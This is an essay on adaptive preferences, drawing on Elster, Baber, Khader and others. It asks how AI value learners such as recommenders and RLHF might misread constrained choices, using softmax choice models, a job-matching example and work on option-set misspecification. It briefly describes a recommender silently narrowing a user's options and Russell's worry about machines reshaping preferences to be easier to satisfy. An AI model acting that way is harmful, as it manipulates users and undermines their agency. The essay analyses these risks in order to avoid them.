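# Testing whether a preference is adapted: larger option sets and corrected beliefs in value learning

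## What the test asks, and why a value learner needs it

An adapted preference is one that a person holds because better options were, or seemed, out of reach while it formed. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and then says that they are sour and he doesn't need them. Similarly, people who grow up with few jobs or schools open to them may stop wanting what they could not have had. Researchers can test whether a person would keep the preference if more options were available, and whether they would keep it if someone corrected their false beliefs. Both tests matter for AI because many AI systems infer what people want from what they choose or say, and then act on the result.

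Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the problem its standard form in a chapter for *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). He was criticizing utilitarianism, which in the version he had in mind judges a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. Suppose a policy keeps the fox away from the grapes. A utilitarian who consults the fox finds no loss, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so because he was sure he would never get them, so the utilitarian is excusing the policy by citing a preference that the policy produced.

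In *Sour Grapes*, Elster raises two objections to the theory that we should satisfy adapted wants. First, if wants adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so the theory gives no guidance. Second, he doubts that satisfying an adapted want is good enough, because the fox in the fable would have done better with the grapes. The first objection concerns an extreme that probably few people reach, but the second applies however little a person has adapted.

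Elster's human example, in his chapter for Sen and Williams, is a farm worker who stays in the countryside although he would earn more in a factory, perhaps because he likes being his own master. An economist who takes that preference as given concludes that moving him to the city would make him worse off. Elster counters with the economist Amartya Sen's remark that preferences about where and how to live typically come from past experience, and that someone who is reluctant to move at first need not dislike the new place forever. How much we can infer about the worker's values from the wage gap then depends on how far his tastes would shift after the move.

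### What a value learner does

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and then acts on the inference. Nobody can write down everything they care about completely and correctly, and a capable machine that pursues an incomplete list may do a lot of damage. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, therefore proposes machines that start out uncertain about human objectives and learn about them from human behaviour, including choices, commands, requests and inaction. In the formal version, which he calls an assistance game, the machine begins with a probability for each candidate account of what the human wants and revises those probabilities as the two interact.

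Simpler value learners are already in wide use. A recommender system, the software that picks which songs or videos to show, infers taste from clicks and listening history. According to Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, the industry has largely given up on users' own ratings because they predict behaviour less well. Chatbot developers do collect ratings. People compare two replies, and the developers train the model towards the kind people pick, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such methods assume preferences represent a person's values well enough to serve as a target. Drawing on their work, Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that preferences may have adapted to constrained circumstances.

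A value learner that takes every choice as evidence of value therefore repeats the utilitarian's mistake with the fox. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel gives three reasons not to align AI with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour: people want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and their preferences are adaptive. On the last point, he quotes Sen's observation that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope may be reconciled to deprivation more easily than someone from a more fortunate background. Gabriel warns that an AI system that responded to such preferences could act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

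Value learning also has a feedback problem that the fable lacks, because a value learner acts on people and then learns from what they do next. Suppose a job-matching service infers that a user wants only home work and stops showing her anything else. Each later click on a home job looks like confirmation, although nobody at the company intended to narrow her choices. Many recommenders also fill the gaps in one user's record with data from users of similar behaviour or background. If those users lacked the same options, their data repeat the error. Russell raises a stronger worry, that a machine might gradually change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if a system is judged only by whether it satisfies preferences, nobody can tell whether it respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want.

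### The softmax rule

The place where the error enters is easier to see with the inference written out. The *option set* is the set of options a person can in fact choose from on a given occasion. *Utility* is a number for how much the person wants an option. A *choice model* is a formula that turns utilities, beliefs and an option set into probabilities of choosing each option. The most common one in value learning is the *softmax rule*, which economists know as logit and AI researchers often call Boltzmann-rational choice. For an option $i$ in the option set $S$, with utility $u_i$,

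$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every option in the set. Under this rule a person picks better options more often but does not always pick the best one. Many authors multiply each utility by a factor $\beta$ that represents how consistent the person is. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely to be chosen, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best one. The formula above sets $\beta$ to 1, which fixes the unit of utility.

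Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the rule to many kinds of human behaviour by treating each as a choice from an option set, even when nobody presented the options. When a person switches off a robot, for example, the two options are switching it off and doing nothing, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

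When someone chooses between two chatbot replies, the softmax rule depends only on the difference between the two utilities. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as the foundational preference model for RLHF. Only differences in utility matter with larger sets too, so an analyst can set any one option's utility to 0 and measure the others relative to it.

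A person's beliefs affect the utilities she acts on. When she doesn't know exactly what an option will bring, she acts on its *expected* utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A woman who believes that office shifts end after dark will count the walk home against the job, even if the shifts end at four. A learner that observes only her choice can't separate her tastes from that belief.

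### Home work and office work

Take a woman who uses an AI job-matching service. When the choice is between paid work that she can do at home and no paid work, she picks the home work 8 times in 10. Put no paid work at 0. Since $e^0 = 1$, the utility $h$ of home work has to satisfy

$$\frac{e^h}{e^h + 1} = 0.8, \quad \text{so} \quad e^h = 4 \quad \text{and} \quad h = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

She has never done office work and says she does not want it. It may be worth 2.4 to her, or 0. If it is worth 2.4, it is much better for her than home work, and a service that hides office listings because of what she said keeps her from the better job. If it is worth 0, it is no better than having no paid work, so she is right to refuse the office jobs that a service would keep recommending if it doubted her stated preference.

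Her record of 8 in 10 fits both values equally well, because office work was never in the option set and so has no term in the formula. Econometricians would say that the data do not identify the utility of office work, meaning that they do not fix it uniquely even if we assume the softmax rule. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls identification the defining challenge of that tradition.

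A learner with the correct option set would still be uncertain how much she values office work. A learner with the wrong option set does worse. Suppose it assumes that office work was available on all ten occasions and she never took it. If office work is worth 0, the probability that she chooses home work is 4/(1 + 4 + 1), or 0.67. If office work is worth 2.4, then since $e^{2.4}$ is about 11, that probability is 4/(1 + 4 + 11), or 0.25. Each time she chooses home work or no work, the odds in favour of 0 over 2.4 therefore grow by a factor of about 2.7. After ten occasions they have grown by a factor of more than 18,000, and the learner is almost certain that she places little value on an option she never had. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when nobody observes the option set directly, the designer may get it wrong, which makes the inference worse.

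Her statement that she does not want the office job does not settle whether her preference is adapted. If nobody would hire women for office jobs where she grew up, that may be why she says this, just as the fox dismissed the grapes because he could not reach them. A learner that takes her statement at face value then has the same problem as the utilitarian.

The numbers are made up, but the situation is common. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) reports a field experiment with 1,670 households in West Bengal, in which a jobs platform offered short-term data work to women who were out of the labour force. Take-up was 15% for an office job and 48% for flexible work at home. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes an experiment in which housewives were twice as likely to prefer low-paid home work as an office job that paid five times more. Husbands in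 a parallel experiment responded more to pay and had no preference about where the job was. Child care does not seem to explain why women refused office work, because those with caring duties accepted it as often as those without.

Several explanations remain. Some of the women may enjoy being at home, and some may be deferring to their families. Others may be wrong about what happens in an office, or may have stopped wanting a kind of job that women around them never get. A value learner that stores "prefers home work" for all of them loses the distinction between these reasons, which the two tests are meant to recover.

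### Two tests and three ways to run them

The *option-set test* checks, by asking or predicting, whether a person would keep a preference if more options were available. For the woman in the example, the added option is office work. The *information test* checks in the same way whether she would keep the preference if someone corrected her false beliefs, for instance about the hours or the walk home. The tests can give different results. She may know exactly what an office job is like but have none available to her, or she may wrongly think that an office job down the road is dangerous.

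Elster's example of a man who misses a promotion shows why one test would not be enough. The man may tell himself, falsely, that his superiors fear his ability, and better information could correct that belief. Or he may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which need not involve any factual mistake. The natural check then is to see what he wants once the job is open to him.

Both tests have a precedent in the same chapter for Sen and Williams, where Elster argues that if a person wants to do something, is free either to do it or not to, and knows this, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. The information test requires more than Elster's condition because it also covers beliefs about what the alternative would be like. Gabriel's "informed preferences", the ones a person would have if rational and informed, are closer to it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026)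 also combines the two concerns, asking, among other things, whether people whose choices AI systems mediate have meaningful options and understand the relevant consequences.

A researcher or a value learner can run either test by prediction, by real offers or by questions.

| | Option-set test | Information test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Add a term for office work to the softmax formula and compute how often she would pick it | Put the true facts about office work in place of her false beliefs and compute her choices again |
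| Real offer | Offer her an office job and see whether she takes it | Give her the facts, or a visit to the office, and then see what she chooses |
| Question | Ask what she would choose if an office job were open to her | Ask what she would choose if the shifts ended at four |

Predicting her choice takes the least effort and requires nothing new from her, but it needs a utility for office work, which is the number in doubt. Making her a real offer avoids this problem but requires an actual job. Asking her questions also takes little effort, but the answers come from the person whose preference is in question.

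A real offer can also include a trial period. Elster suggests a policy of experimentation that would let people learn about new alternatives without committing themselves. In the example, the woman could spend a month in the office job while her home work stays open to her, and the service would then ask her again which she wants.

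## Deciding beforehand what would count as a positive result

Suppose the job-matching service offers the woman an office job and she turns it down. One engineer at the company concludes that she never wanted office work. Another wants to wait, because the woman has had the offer for a week after a lifetime without one. If the engineers did not agree beforehand on what a refusal would mean, each can keep their opinion whatever she does next.

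### Four explanations and their predictions

All the company knows is that she never takes office work. At least four explanations fit that record:

- Missing option: she would have taken an office job at any time, but nobody offered her one.
- Mistaken belief: she could have had an office job, but she believed something false about it, for instance that the shifts end after dark.
- Adapted preference: office jobs were out of reach while her tastes formed, so she came not to want one, and she goes on not wanting one for some time after the obstacle has gone.
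- Settled preference: she prefers home work, and would still prefer it with an office job on offer, the facts in hand and a spell of office life behind her.

With the utilities from the earlier example, the softmax rule gives a prediction for each explanation. If office work is worth 2.4 to her, she picks it over home work with probability 11/(11 + 4), or 0.73. If she acts as though it is worth 0, the probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. People rarely choose a job many times, so these numbers are easier to read as the share of women like her who would pick office work.

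| Explanation | Offer | Offer with correct information | Both, plus a trial period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing option | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Mistaken belief | 20% | 73% | 73% |
| Adapted preference | 20% | 20% | rises from 20% towards 73% |
| Settled preference | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A woman with the mistaken belief acts as though the office job were worth 0 until someone tells her the real hours, whereas the job's actual value to a woman with an adapted preference rises as she gets used to the work.

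Women with adapted preferences and women with settled ones behave the same way until the trial period, so a company that only makes offers and hands out leaflets can't tell them apart, however many women it studies. We learn even less from an offer alone. In the West Bengal experiment, 15 per cent of women took up an office job. We can infer that most of the others were not simply waiting for an offer, but any of the remaining explanations may be true of them.

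Real groups will also be mixtures. If 40 per cent of women choose the office after an offer, perhaps 38 per cent of the group lacked only the option and the rest belong elsewhere in the table. The same result could also occur if all the women are alike and value office work at about 1. The company can tell these cases apart only by following the same women from one stage to the next, or by watching each of them choose several times.

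### Testing Elster's criterion

In the table, "adapted" describes only a preference that persists after the obstacle that produced it is gone. Not every philosopher would call such a preference adapted. By Elster's criterion, necessity has not shaped a want if the person is free to act on it, is free not to, and knows they have both freedoms.

The day after the offer, all the women can have either job and know it, so by this criterion, those who choose home work do not make that choice due to necessity. This is correct for the women with a settled preference but wrong for those with an adapted one, who mostly refuse the office because office jobs were out of reach when their tastes formed. The criterion fails for them because it depends only on what a woman is free to do now, and a preference can persist after the conditions that produced it have changed.

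Elster could attribute the women's reluctance to habit, since he grants that other disreputable mechanisms may have shaped a want that passes his criterion. But that narrows "adaptive" to wants that vanish as soon as the obstacle does. The women who best fit this narrower meaning are those who lacked only the option. They said they didn't want office work while they couldn't have it, and took it when they could. Calling the other women's reluctance habit doesn't help a value learner, which would still record a preference for home work that some months in an office would undo.

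The criterion can be used even where nobody can run a trial. In *Can we trust the poor?*, a thesis on measuring poverty, Duterme (2021) proposes a rule of this kind. A person does not count as poor if she prefers what she has to the bundle of goods that marks the poverty line and she could have had that bundle. If she could not have had it, her preference does not show whether she is poor.

Elster also describes weaker evidence that requires no offer. If a person wants to do many things that she isn't free to do, her wants in general probably don't shrink to fit her options. A woman who says she would love to own a shop and travel, neither of which she can afford, is less likely to have adapted her preferences than a woman who wants only what she can have. A service could learn this from a short conversation, though she might still have adapted the particular preference being tested.

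### When the preference changes during the trial

If the share choosing the office rises during the trial, the women may have discovered that office work suits them. Or they may be adapting again, this time to the office, and would come to like whatever job they had. Elster allows that a person whose options change may either readapt to the new ones or stop adapting altogether. One sign that she has stopped is that she most wants something she still can't have. For example, a woman who has just started in the office might already want to run it.

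Elster also considers what happens when the person returns to her earlier circumstances. If the office closes and the woman soon ranks home work first again, her preference was following her circumstances. If she still wants the office, she probably learned something about it. Elster does not treat this as a definition, because an addiction can also be hard to reverse, and a person who has learned one thing can change her mind by learning more. Still, it implies another stage, missing from the table, in which the company withdraws the office job and measures the preference again.

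Elster tentatively offers a formal condition too. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two option sets, and write $x\,P_1\,y$ if the person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ when $S_1$ is what she can choose from, and similarly for $P_2$. The condition for autonomous preferences is that there is no pair of options, available or not, for which

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x$$

A person may become indifferent between two things she used to rank, or start to rank two things she used to be indifferent between, but she may not reverse a strict ranking. Elster imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last.

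The woman with an adapted preference violates this condition, since she ranks home work above the office before the trial and below it afterwards. The woman who lacked only the option does not, because she would have chosen the office throughout. But a woman who tries office work and finds that she was wrong about it also reverses her ranking, and Elster thinks social choices should rest on preferences that people form that way. A violation can therefore show that a ranking changed, but the company still needs the return stage to find out what kind of change it was.

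Mongin (1991) points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that Elster's criteria conflict in Elster's own main example, the Industrial Revolution. Before it, people in the example prefer their pre-industrial life to an industrial one. Afterwards they prefer the industrial life, but most want a still better version that they can't have, so they seem to have stopped adapting. But they have also reversed a strict ranking, so their preferences fail the formal condition. A company that planned to use both criteria would need to decide which takes priority.

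Mongin also doubts that people can always rank options they cannot have. This doubt matters most at the return stage, because once the office has closed, the woman has no choice to make about it and the company has to go back to asking her. Habit and learning also look the same to an observer. Mongin's example is a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back to the countryside full of nostalgia. He knows both lives, so he may be well informed, or he may just miss what he was used to.

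### Did the fox change his mind?

The philosopher H. E. Baber denies that the fox's preference changed. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, defines a preference as a disposition to choose. A person prefers one thing to another if she would choose it after due deliberation, given all the relevant information. She need not long for it, or even have heard of it. On this definition the fox preferred the grapes all along, because he would always have jumped for them if they had come within reach. He lost only the craving and the frustration of being unable to satisfy it.

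Baber's main human case is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, reports that the kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, and that Jayamma neither complained nor wasted time yearning for anything else. According to Baber, Nussbaum takes this for a deformed preference, when a simple ranking would explain it. Jayamma would most like a better job, then her present job without frustration, and last her present job with frustration. She had seen how things went for women like her and reasonably concluded that no better job was coming, so she took the better of the two remaining options by not getting upset. Her tastes need not have changed, so she belongs in the missing-option row.

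Another woman in Nussbaum's book, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her, because she thought she would be homeless if she left. In fact, her family was willing to take her back, and she left once she discovered this. Baber counts her case as a factual error.

Nussbaum and Baber disagree most sharply about a group of women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. The women seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme came to their village, and then they began to protest. Nussbaum concludes that the programme challenged entrenched preferences, which habit, fear and low expectations can deform. Baber thinks the women had preferred clean water all along and had now learned that they might get it. Both accounts fit what happened. Offering the women clean water before the programme began would have helped to distinguish the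 two accounts, since Baber would expect them to accept as soon as they believed the offer. That prediction seems safe for clean water, which few people would turn down, but less safe for office jobs.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, the robbers held several employees hostage in the vault. The hostages became attached to their captors, rejected help from the government and defended the robbers afterwards. Unlike the fox, they refused an option they knew well when it became available, so their behaviour matches the settled row of the table. Our only reason to think their preferences changed is our assumption that they disliked bank robbers beforehand. By this standard, a company might find adapted preferences among the women who refuse the office at every stage, but it would need a record of what they wanted before office jobs became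 unavailable to them.

The weak point in Baber's account is the phrase "all the relevant information", because Baber counts not knowing what an option is like as one reason people fail to choose what they prefer. If a woman comes to want the office after six months in it, Baber can say that she preferred it from the start and lacked information about office life. The adapted row then becomes another case of ignorance, and almost no change of mind could count as adaptation. The substantive question is whether those months taught her something or gave her a new taste. The return stage can help answer it, since after leaving the office she would keep what she had learned but might lose a taste that came from habit.

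### "Would survive" and "has survived"

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader drops Elster's requirement that adaptation be unconscious or irrational. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that do not support flourishing, and we believe that scrutiny and better conditions might persuade people to change it. A preference that would survive better conditions is therefore not adaptive. In a 2012 version of the account, Khader lets exposure to the facts play the same role as better conditions, so a preference that rests on a mistaken belief can also be adaptive.

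No percentage in the table is enough on its own to meet this definition. Suppose home work gives the woman a decent income, company and time for her children. Even if the share choosing the office rose to 73 per cent during the trial, Khader would have no reason to call the earlier preference adaptive, because it was consistent with basic flourishing. If home work kept her poor and isolated, the same rise would count as a positive result. A company that adopts this definition has to define flourishing before it sees any results, and users may disagree with its answer.

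The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo (2016) argues that a preference is autonomous, and so not adaptive, only if it has already survived reflection in the light of better alternatives. Suppose a value learner predicts, from the records of similar women, that a woman who does home work would still choose it if an office job were open to her. If the prediction is right, Khader can accept her preference as it stands, but Terlazzo cannot, because the woman has not yet had a real offer of an office job to think about.

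Terlazzo's requirement guards against a learner that trusts its own bad predictions. But a woman with an adapted preference might appear to meet it by thinking carefully about the office job and turning it down, even if a few months of working there would have changed her mind. Khader and Terlazzo agree that the alternative has to be genuinely valuable, so a woman who refuses a badly paid job in an unsafe office has shown little about her preferences.

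### When someone adapts on purpose

A person can also trim her wants deliberately, which Elster calls character planning and associates with the Stoics and Buddhists. A woman might see that no office will hire her, decide there is no point in being miserable about it, and teach herself to enjoy working at home. Her neighbour might end up with the same preference without noticing the change. Both preferences changed because office jobs were out of reach, and both women might refuse an office job at first and come to like it during a trial, which would put them in the same row of the table.

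Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the difference is whether the explanation has to be hidden from the person. He calls an influence covert if it would stop explaining her preference once she knew about it. The fox thinks he has lost interest because the grapes are sour. If he realised that he thought them sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could not go on rejecting them for being sour. The woman who trained herself to like home work already knows the explanation, so she doesn't have this problem. On Colburn's view, an influence is not covert merely because the person is unaware of it, since people form most of their preferences without thinking about it, and nobody supposes that ordinary hunger threatens their autonomy.

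Asking each woman whether she is glad to have her preference may not tell the company whether the preference is adapted. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman in which a wife raised to believe she should obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. Her wish to be obedient may itself result from the few options open to an independent woman, so her approval of her own obedience would not show that she arrived at it freely.

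Elster suggests two differences between unconscious adaptation and deliberate planning that might show up in behaviour. Unconscious adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people want less than they could get. It also usually lowers the value of what is out of reach, whereas a deliberate planner raises the value of what she has. Mongin objects that Elster has no test for overshooting, and that utility has no natural zero, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has raised the value of one option or lowered the value of another.

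With a third option, the company could partly answer the second objection. Suppose the woman once valued office work at 2.4, home work at ln 4 and having no paid work at 0. If she lowers her value for office work by 2.4, she will choose it over home work 20 per cent of the time, and will choose home work over having no paid work 80 per cent of the time, as before. If she instead raises her value for home work by 2.4, she will still choose office work over home work 20 per cent of the time, but will now choose home work over having no paid work 98 per cent of the time. This works only if she still values having no paid work at 0 and someone recorded her choices before she adapted.

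Colburn's definition also suggests that, besides the facts about the office, the company could tell her its suspicion about why she doesn't want to work there. If she trained herself, she would learn nothing new, but if she adapted unconsciously, she might drop the preference, or find other reasons for it and keep it. Colburn notes that people who learn that subliminal advertising gave them a desire don't always lose it, so if she keeps her preference, the company still won't know where it came from.

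### What to write down before the test

The company should first describe the office job in enough detail for someone else to make the same offer, including the pay, the hours, the commute and whether she can keep her home work. She also has to believe the offer. Baber notes that people who have only known bad conditions may not accept a better option at once, because they reasonably doubt that the improvement is real. A woman who refuses in the first week could therefore want the job but expect it to disappear. Asking her whether she thinks the job will still exist in a year would identify some of these cases.

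The company should also list the beliefs it plans to correct, record what she believed beforehand, and check that she believes the correction. It has to decide whether moral argument counts as information. Khader's definition allows this, but a strict information test corrects only false beliefs. If a programme tells women both that better jobs exist and that they deserve them, nobody can tell afterwards which message caused any change in their preferences. The same problem affects the Andhra Pradesh case if the programme combined the two.

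The length of the trial can decide the result. Suppose that every six months in the office closes half the remaining gap between 0 and 2.4. After one month the share choosing the office would be 25 per cent, after six months 45 per cent, and after a year 60 per cent. A company that stopped the trial after a month could easily mistake these women for women with a settled preference. But longer trials also have drawbacks. Elster remarks that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose better between town and country, but would have less substance as persons.

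The size of change that counts as positive depends on how many women take part. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real difference), about a dozen women in each group are enough to tell 73 per cent from 20 per cent. Telling 45 from 20 takes just over 50 in each group, and telling 25 from 20 takes about 1,100. The company should therefore choose the trial length and the number of women together.

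The company should also decide how to read results that match no row. Elster describes people who prefer London when they live in Paris and Paris when they live in London. Women with similar preferences might rush to join the office when it opens and lose interest once they work there. A fall from 73 per cent to 20 could also mean that the office was worse than expected, so the company might plan to ask women who leave why they did.

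The threshold matters even more when judging an individual woman, because she may get only one offer. Suppose the company initially thinks there is an even chance that she lacked only the option. If she refuses the offer, that chance falls to about one in four. If the service then permanently hides office jobs from every woman in her position who refuses, it will be wrong about roughly a quarter of them.

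## Establishing which options the person really had

The job-matching service can learn about a woman's tastes from her refusal of an office job only if she could have taken the job. The service therefore has to find out which options she had before it runs either test.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the service wrongly assumes office work was on offer. If it starts at even odds and sees her choose home work five times, the odds that office work is worth 0 to her rather than 2.4 rise to

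$$\left(\frac{1 + 4 + 11}{1 + 4 + 1}\right)^5 \approx 135 \text{ to } 1$$

With the true option set, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Most of the confidence in the first calculation came from assuming that office work was on offer, so even a little doubt about that makes a big difference. If office work is worth 2.4 to her and was on offer, the chance of five home-work choices in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If it was never on offer, the chance is about 1 in 3. So if a service allows even a 5 per cent chance that the office was closed to her, it should put the odds that she prefers home work to office work at only about 8 to 1. With a 50 per cent chance, the odds should be about 1.4 to 1.

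### Five ways to get the option set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gave this error its first formal treatment in value learning. In its example, a supermarket sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The cheap pack was in the shopper's option set but not in the *consideration set*, the options a person notices and weighs. The purchase is therefore not evidence that the shopper prefers the flashy pack to the cheap one.

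Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by comparing the options the person had with the options the robot assumes they had. A class is labelled A if the person had the best option from the two sets combined, and B if only the robot's set contains that option.

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out options the person had | 0.04 |
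| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because if every option in the robot's set is also in the person's, the best option can't be in the robot's set alone. The classes also exclude cases in which the person picks an option missing from the robot's set. That choice would show that the set was wrong, and the robot could then fall back on some safe behaviour.

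The regret figures come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares. A simulated person took the available route with the highest true reward, which depended on reaching the goal (worth 2), touching lava and the number of steps. The robot saw the route and used the softmax rule to infer the reward, once assuming the person's real option set and once assuming a wrong one. Regret is how much worse the robot then performed, by the person's true reward, because it assumed the wrong set. A negative figure means the error helped. Each mean covers 24 cases with randomly drawn option sets.

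The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst of which was 24.7. In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person had only bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared it with shorter routes that had even less lava, and inferred that the person wanted to walk a long way through lava.

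### Should a learner assume a large option set?

If office work is worth 2.4 to the woman and she never had access to it, a service that includes it among her options makes an error of class B2 or B3. The 135-to-1 mistake is a B2 error, because the service listed every option she had and added office work. The service makes a B3 error if it also leaves out the option of no paid work because it counts only jobs. Its list then contains only home work and office work, so home work is the worst item. Each choice of home work multiplies the odds by (4 + 11)/(4 + 1), or 3, and five choices take them to 243 to 1.

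Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This helps a little here, since adding "no paid work" to the list reduces the error from 243:1 to 135:1. But the error can't become A2, because A2 requires that the woman had her best option, and lengthening the company's list doesn't change which options she had.

If office work were worth 0 to her, she would be an A2 case and home work would be her best option. The same false assumption would then move the service 135 to 1 towards the right answer. So assuming a large option set works well for people who lacked no option they would have wanted, and badly for everyone else. The service would need to know already which group she belongs to.

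Freedman and colleagues also prove that in some conditions assuming the wrong option set does no harm on average. This holds for two option sets when the person would choose the same thing from both, and the robot is as likely to mistake the smaller set for the larger as the reverse. Whatever the robot loses from one mistake it gains from the other, so the average regret is zero.

We can't safely assume either condition for the woman. The option-set test is meant to find out whether she would choose the same thing if she could also have an office job. The errors are also likely to run in one direction, because a company that works from job listings will more often count jobs that were closed to poor women as options they had than miss offices that would have hired them.

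The gridworld figures don't predict how much harm a job service would do. Freedman and colleagues call their randomly drawn option sets unrealistic. In one simulation with a more natural mismatch, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed a wider choice. The regret was 0.666, about a third of the value of reaching the goal.

### The case for assuming too few options

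Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, address the same problem and give the opposite advice. They describe someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The controls are so difficult that even the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes people can make any movement infers that the person wants to spill it.

They prove two worst-case results for people who always pick their best available option. A robot that assumes the person had more options than they really did can become certain of the wrong goal, whereas one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing. The two papers differ partly because Freedman and colleagues average over random option sets. A company that worries about deprived users should care more about the worst case, because those are the users it will misread.

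The papers' results on confidence also conflict. In the gridworlds, robots that assumed a person had more options than they really did tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey, again assuming that people are perfectly consistent, prove that such robots are overconfident. The office example, where the service reaches odds of 135 to 1 on no evidence, fits their result better.

A service that followed their advice would leave office work off the list unless it knew that she could have had an office job. But it would then learn nothing about office work from women who turned down real offers it didn't know about. The advice has had only a small test with people. Ten students taught a robot arm three tasks, and the robot inferred their aims more accurately when it compared their movements only with similar or simpler ones. A simpler version of a job is harder to define than a simpler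 movement.

Jonnavittula and Losey show why the service would be slow to learn people's options if it just waited for people to use them. If a person has two options, with utilities of 1 and 0, and chooses fairly consistently ($\beta = 5$), there is at most a 29 per cent chance that they will pick the worse one even once in 50 choices. An option can therefore be missing from a long record even though the person had it all along.

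Some AI researchers infer from people's behaviour what those people could not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of goals and constraints can account for the same behaviour. Researchers usually solve this by assuming that the goals are known and inferring only the constraints. A value learner can't do this because it is trying to learn the goals.

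Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer people's preferences and constraints together. They simulated travellers who liked grass and travellers who liked rocks, none of whom could cross water. Their method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no traveller had happened to visit. A job service could make the same mistake by concluding that an office refuses women when the women nearby don't want to work there.

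### How economists handle options they can't see

Economists often have records of what people chose but not of what they chose from. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, distinguish two reasons. Sometimes nobody recorded the options, such as which hospitals a doctor offered a patient. In other cases, people considered only some of the available options because they overlooked the others or didn't bother to look for them. If a person had only one option, her choice "reveals nothing about her preferences".

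Suppose 10 per cent of the women in a district do office work, they all have the same utilities, and nobody recorded who could have had an office job. If office work is worth 2.4, women with access to it choose it 69 per cent of the time, so about 15 per cent of the women must have had access. If it is worth 0, women with access choose it only 17 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent must have had access. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same data.

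To separate tastes from access, economists look for something that changes one but not the other. The assumption that it leaves the other unchanged is called an *exclusion restriction*. Suppose offices raise pay enough to add 1 to the utility of office work, without changing access. If few women had access, the share in office work rises from 10 per cent to only 12, because most of those who could take the job already had. If many had access but didn't much like the job, the share rises to 21 per cent. Economists could also use something that changes access but not tastes, such as a new bus route. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) summarises work by Agarwal and Somaini that uses one set of factors that changes only tastes and another that changes only access.

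Adapted preferences make these assumptions harder to defend. If the offices in a district have refused to hire women for decades, they have limited women's options and probably changed their tastes as well. Comparing that district with another would mix the effect of fewer options with the effect of different tastes. A bus route that opened last month is better for this purpose because tastes have had little time to adjust. The pay rise is a problem if it also changes whether a woman can take the job, for instance because a husband who had forbidden it now allows it.

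Without such assumptions, even perfect data on how choices respond to prices may not be enough to tell which options people considered. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove this for a broad class of preferences. For any group of people who each ignore some options, a second group could make the same choices while considering every option, because they dislike the ones the first group ignores too much to pick them. The proof constructs the second group by giving each ignored option a utility below that of every option the original person considered.

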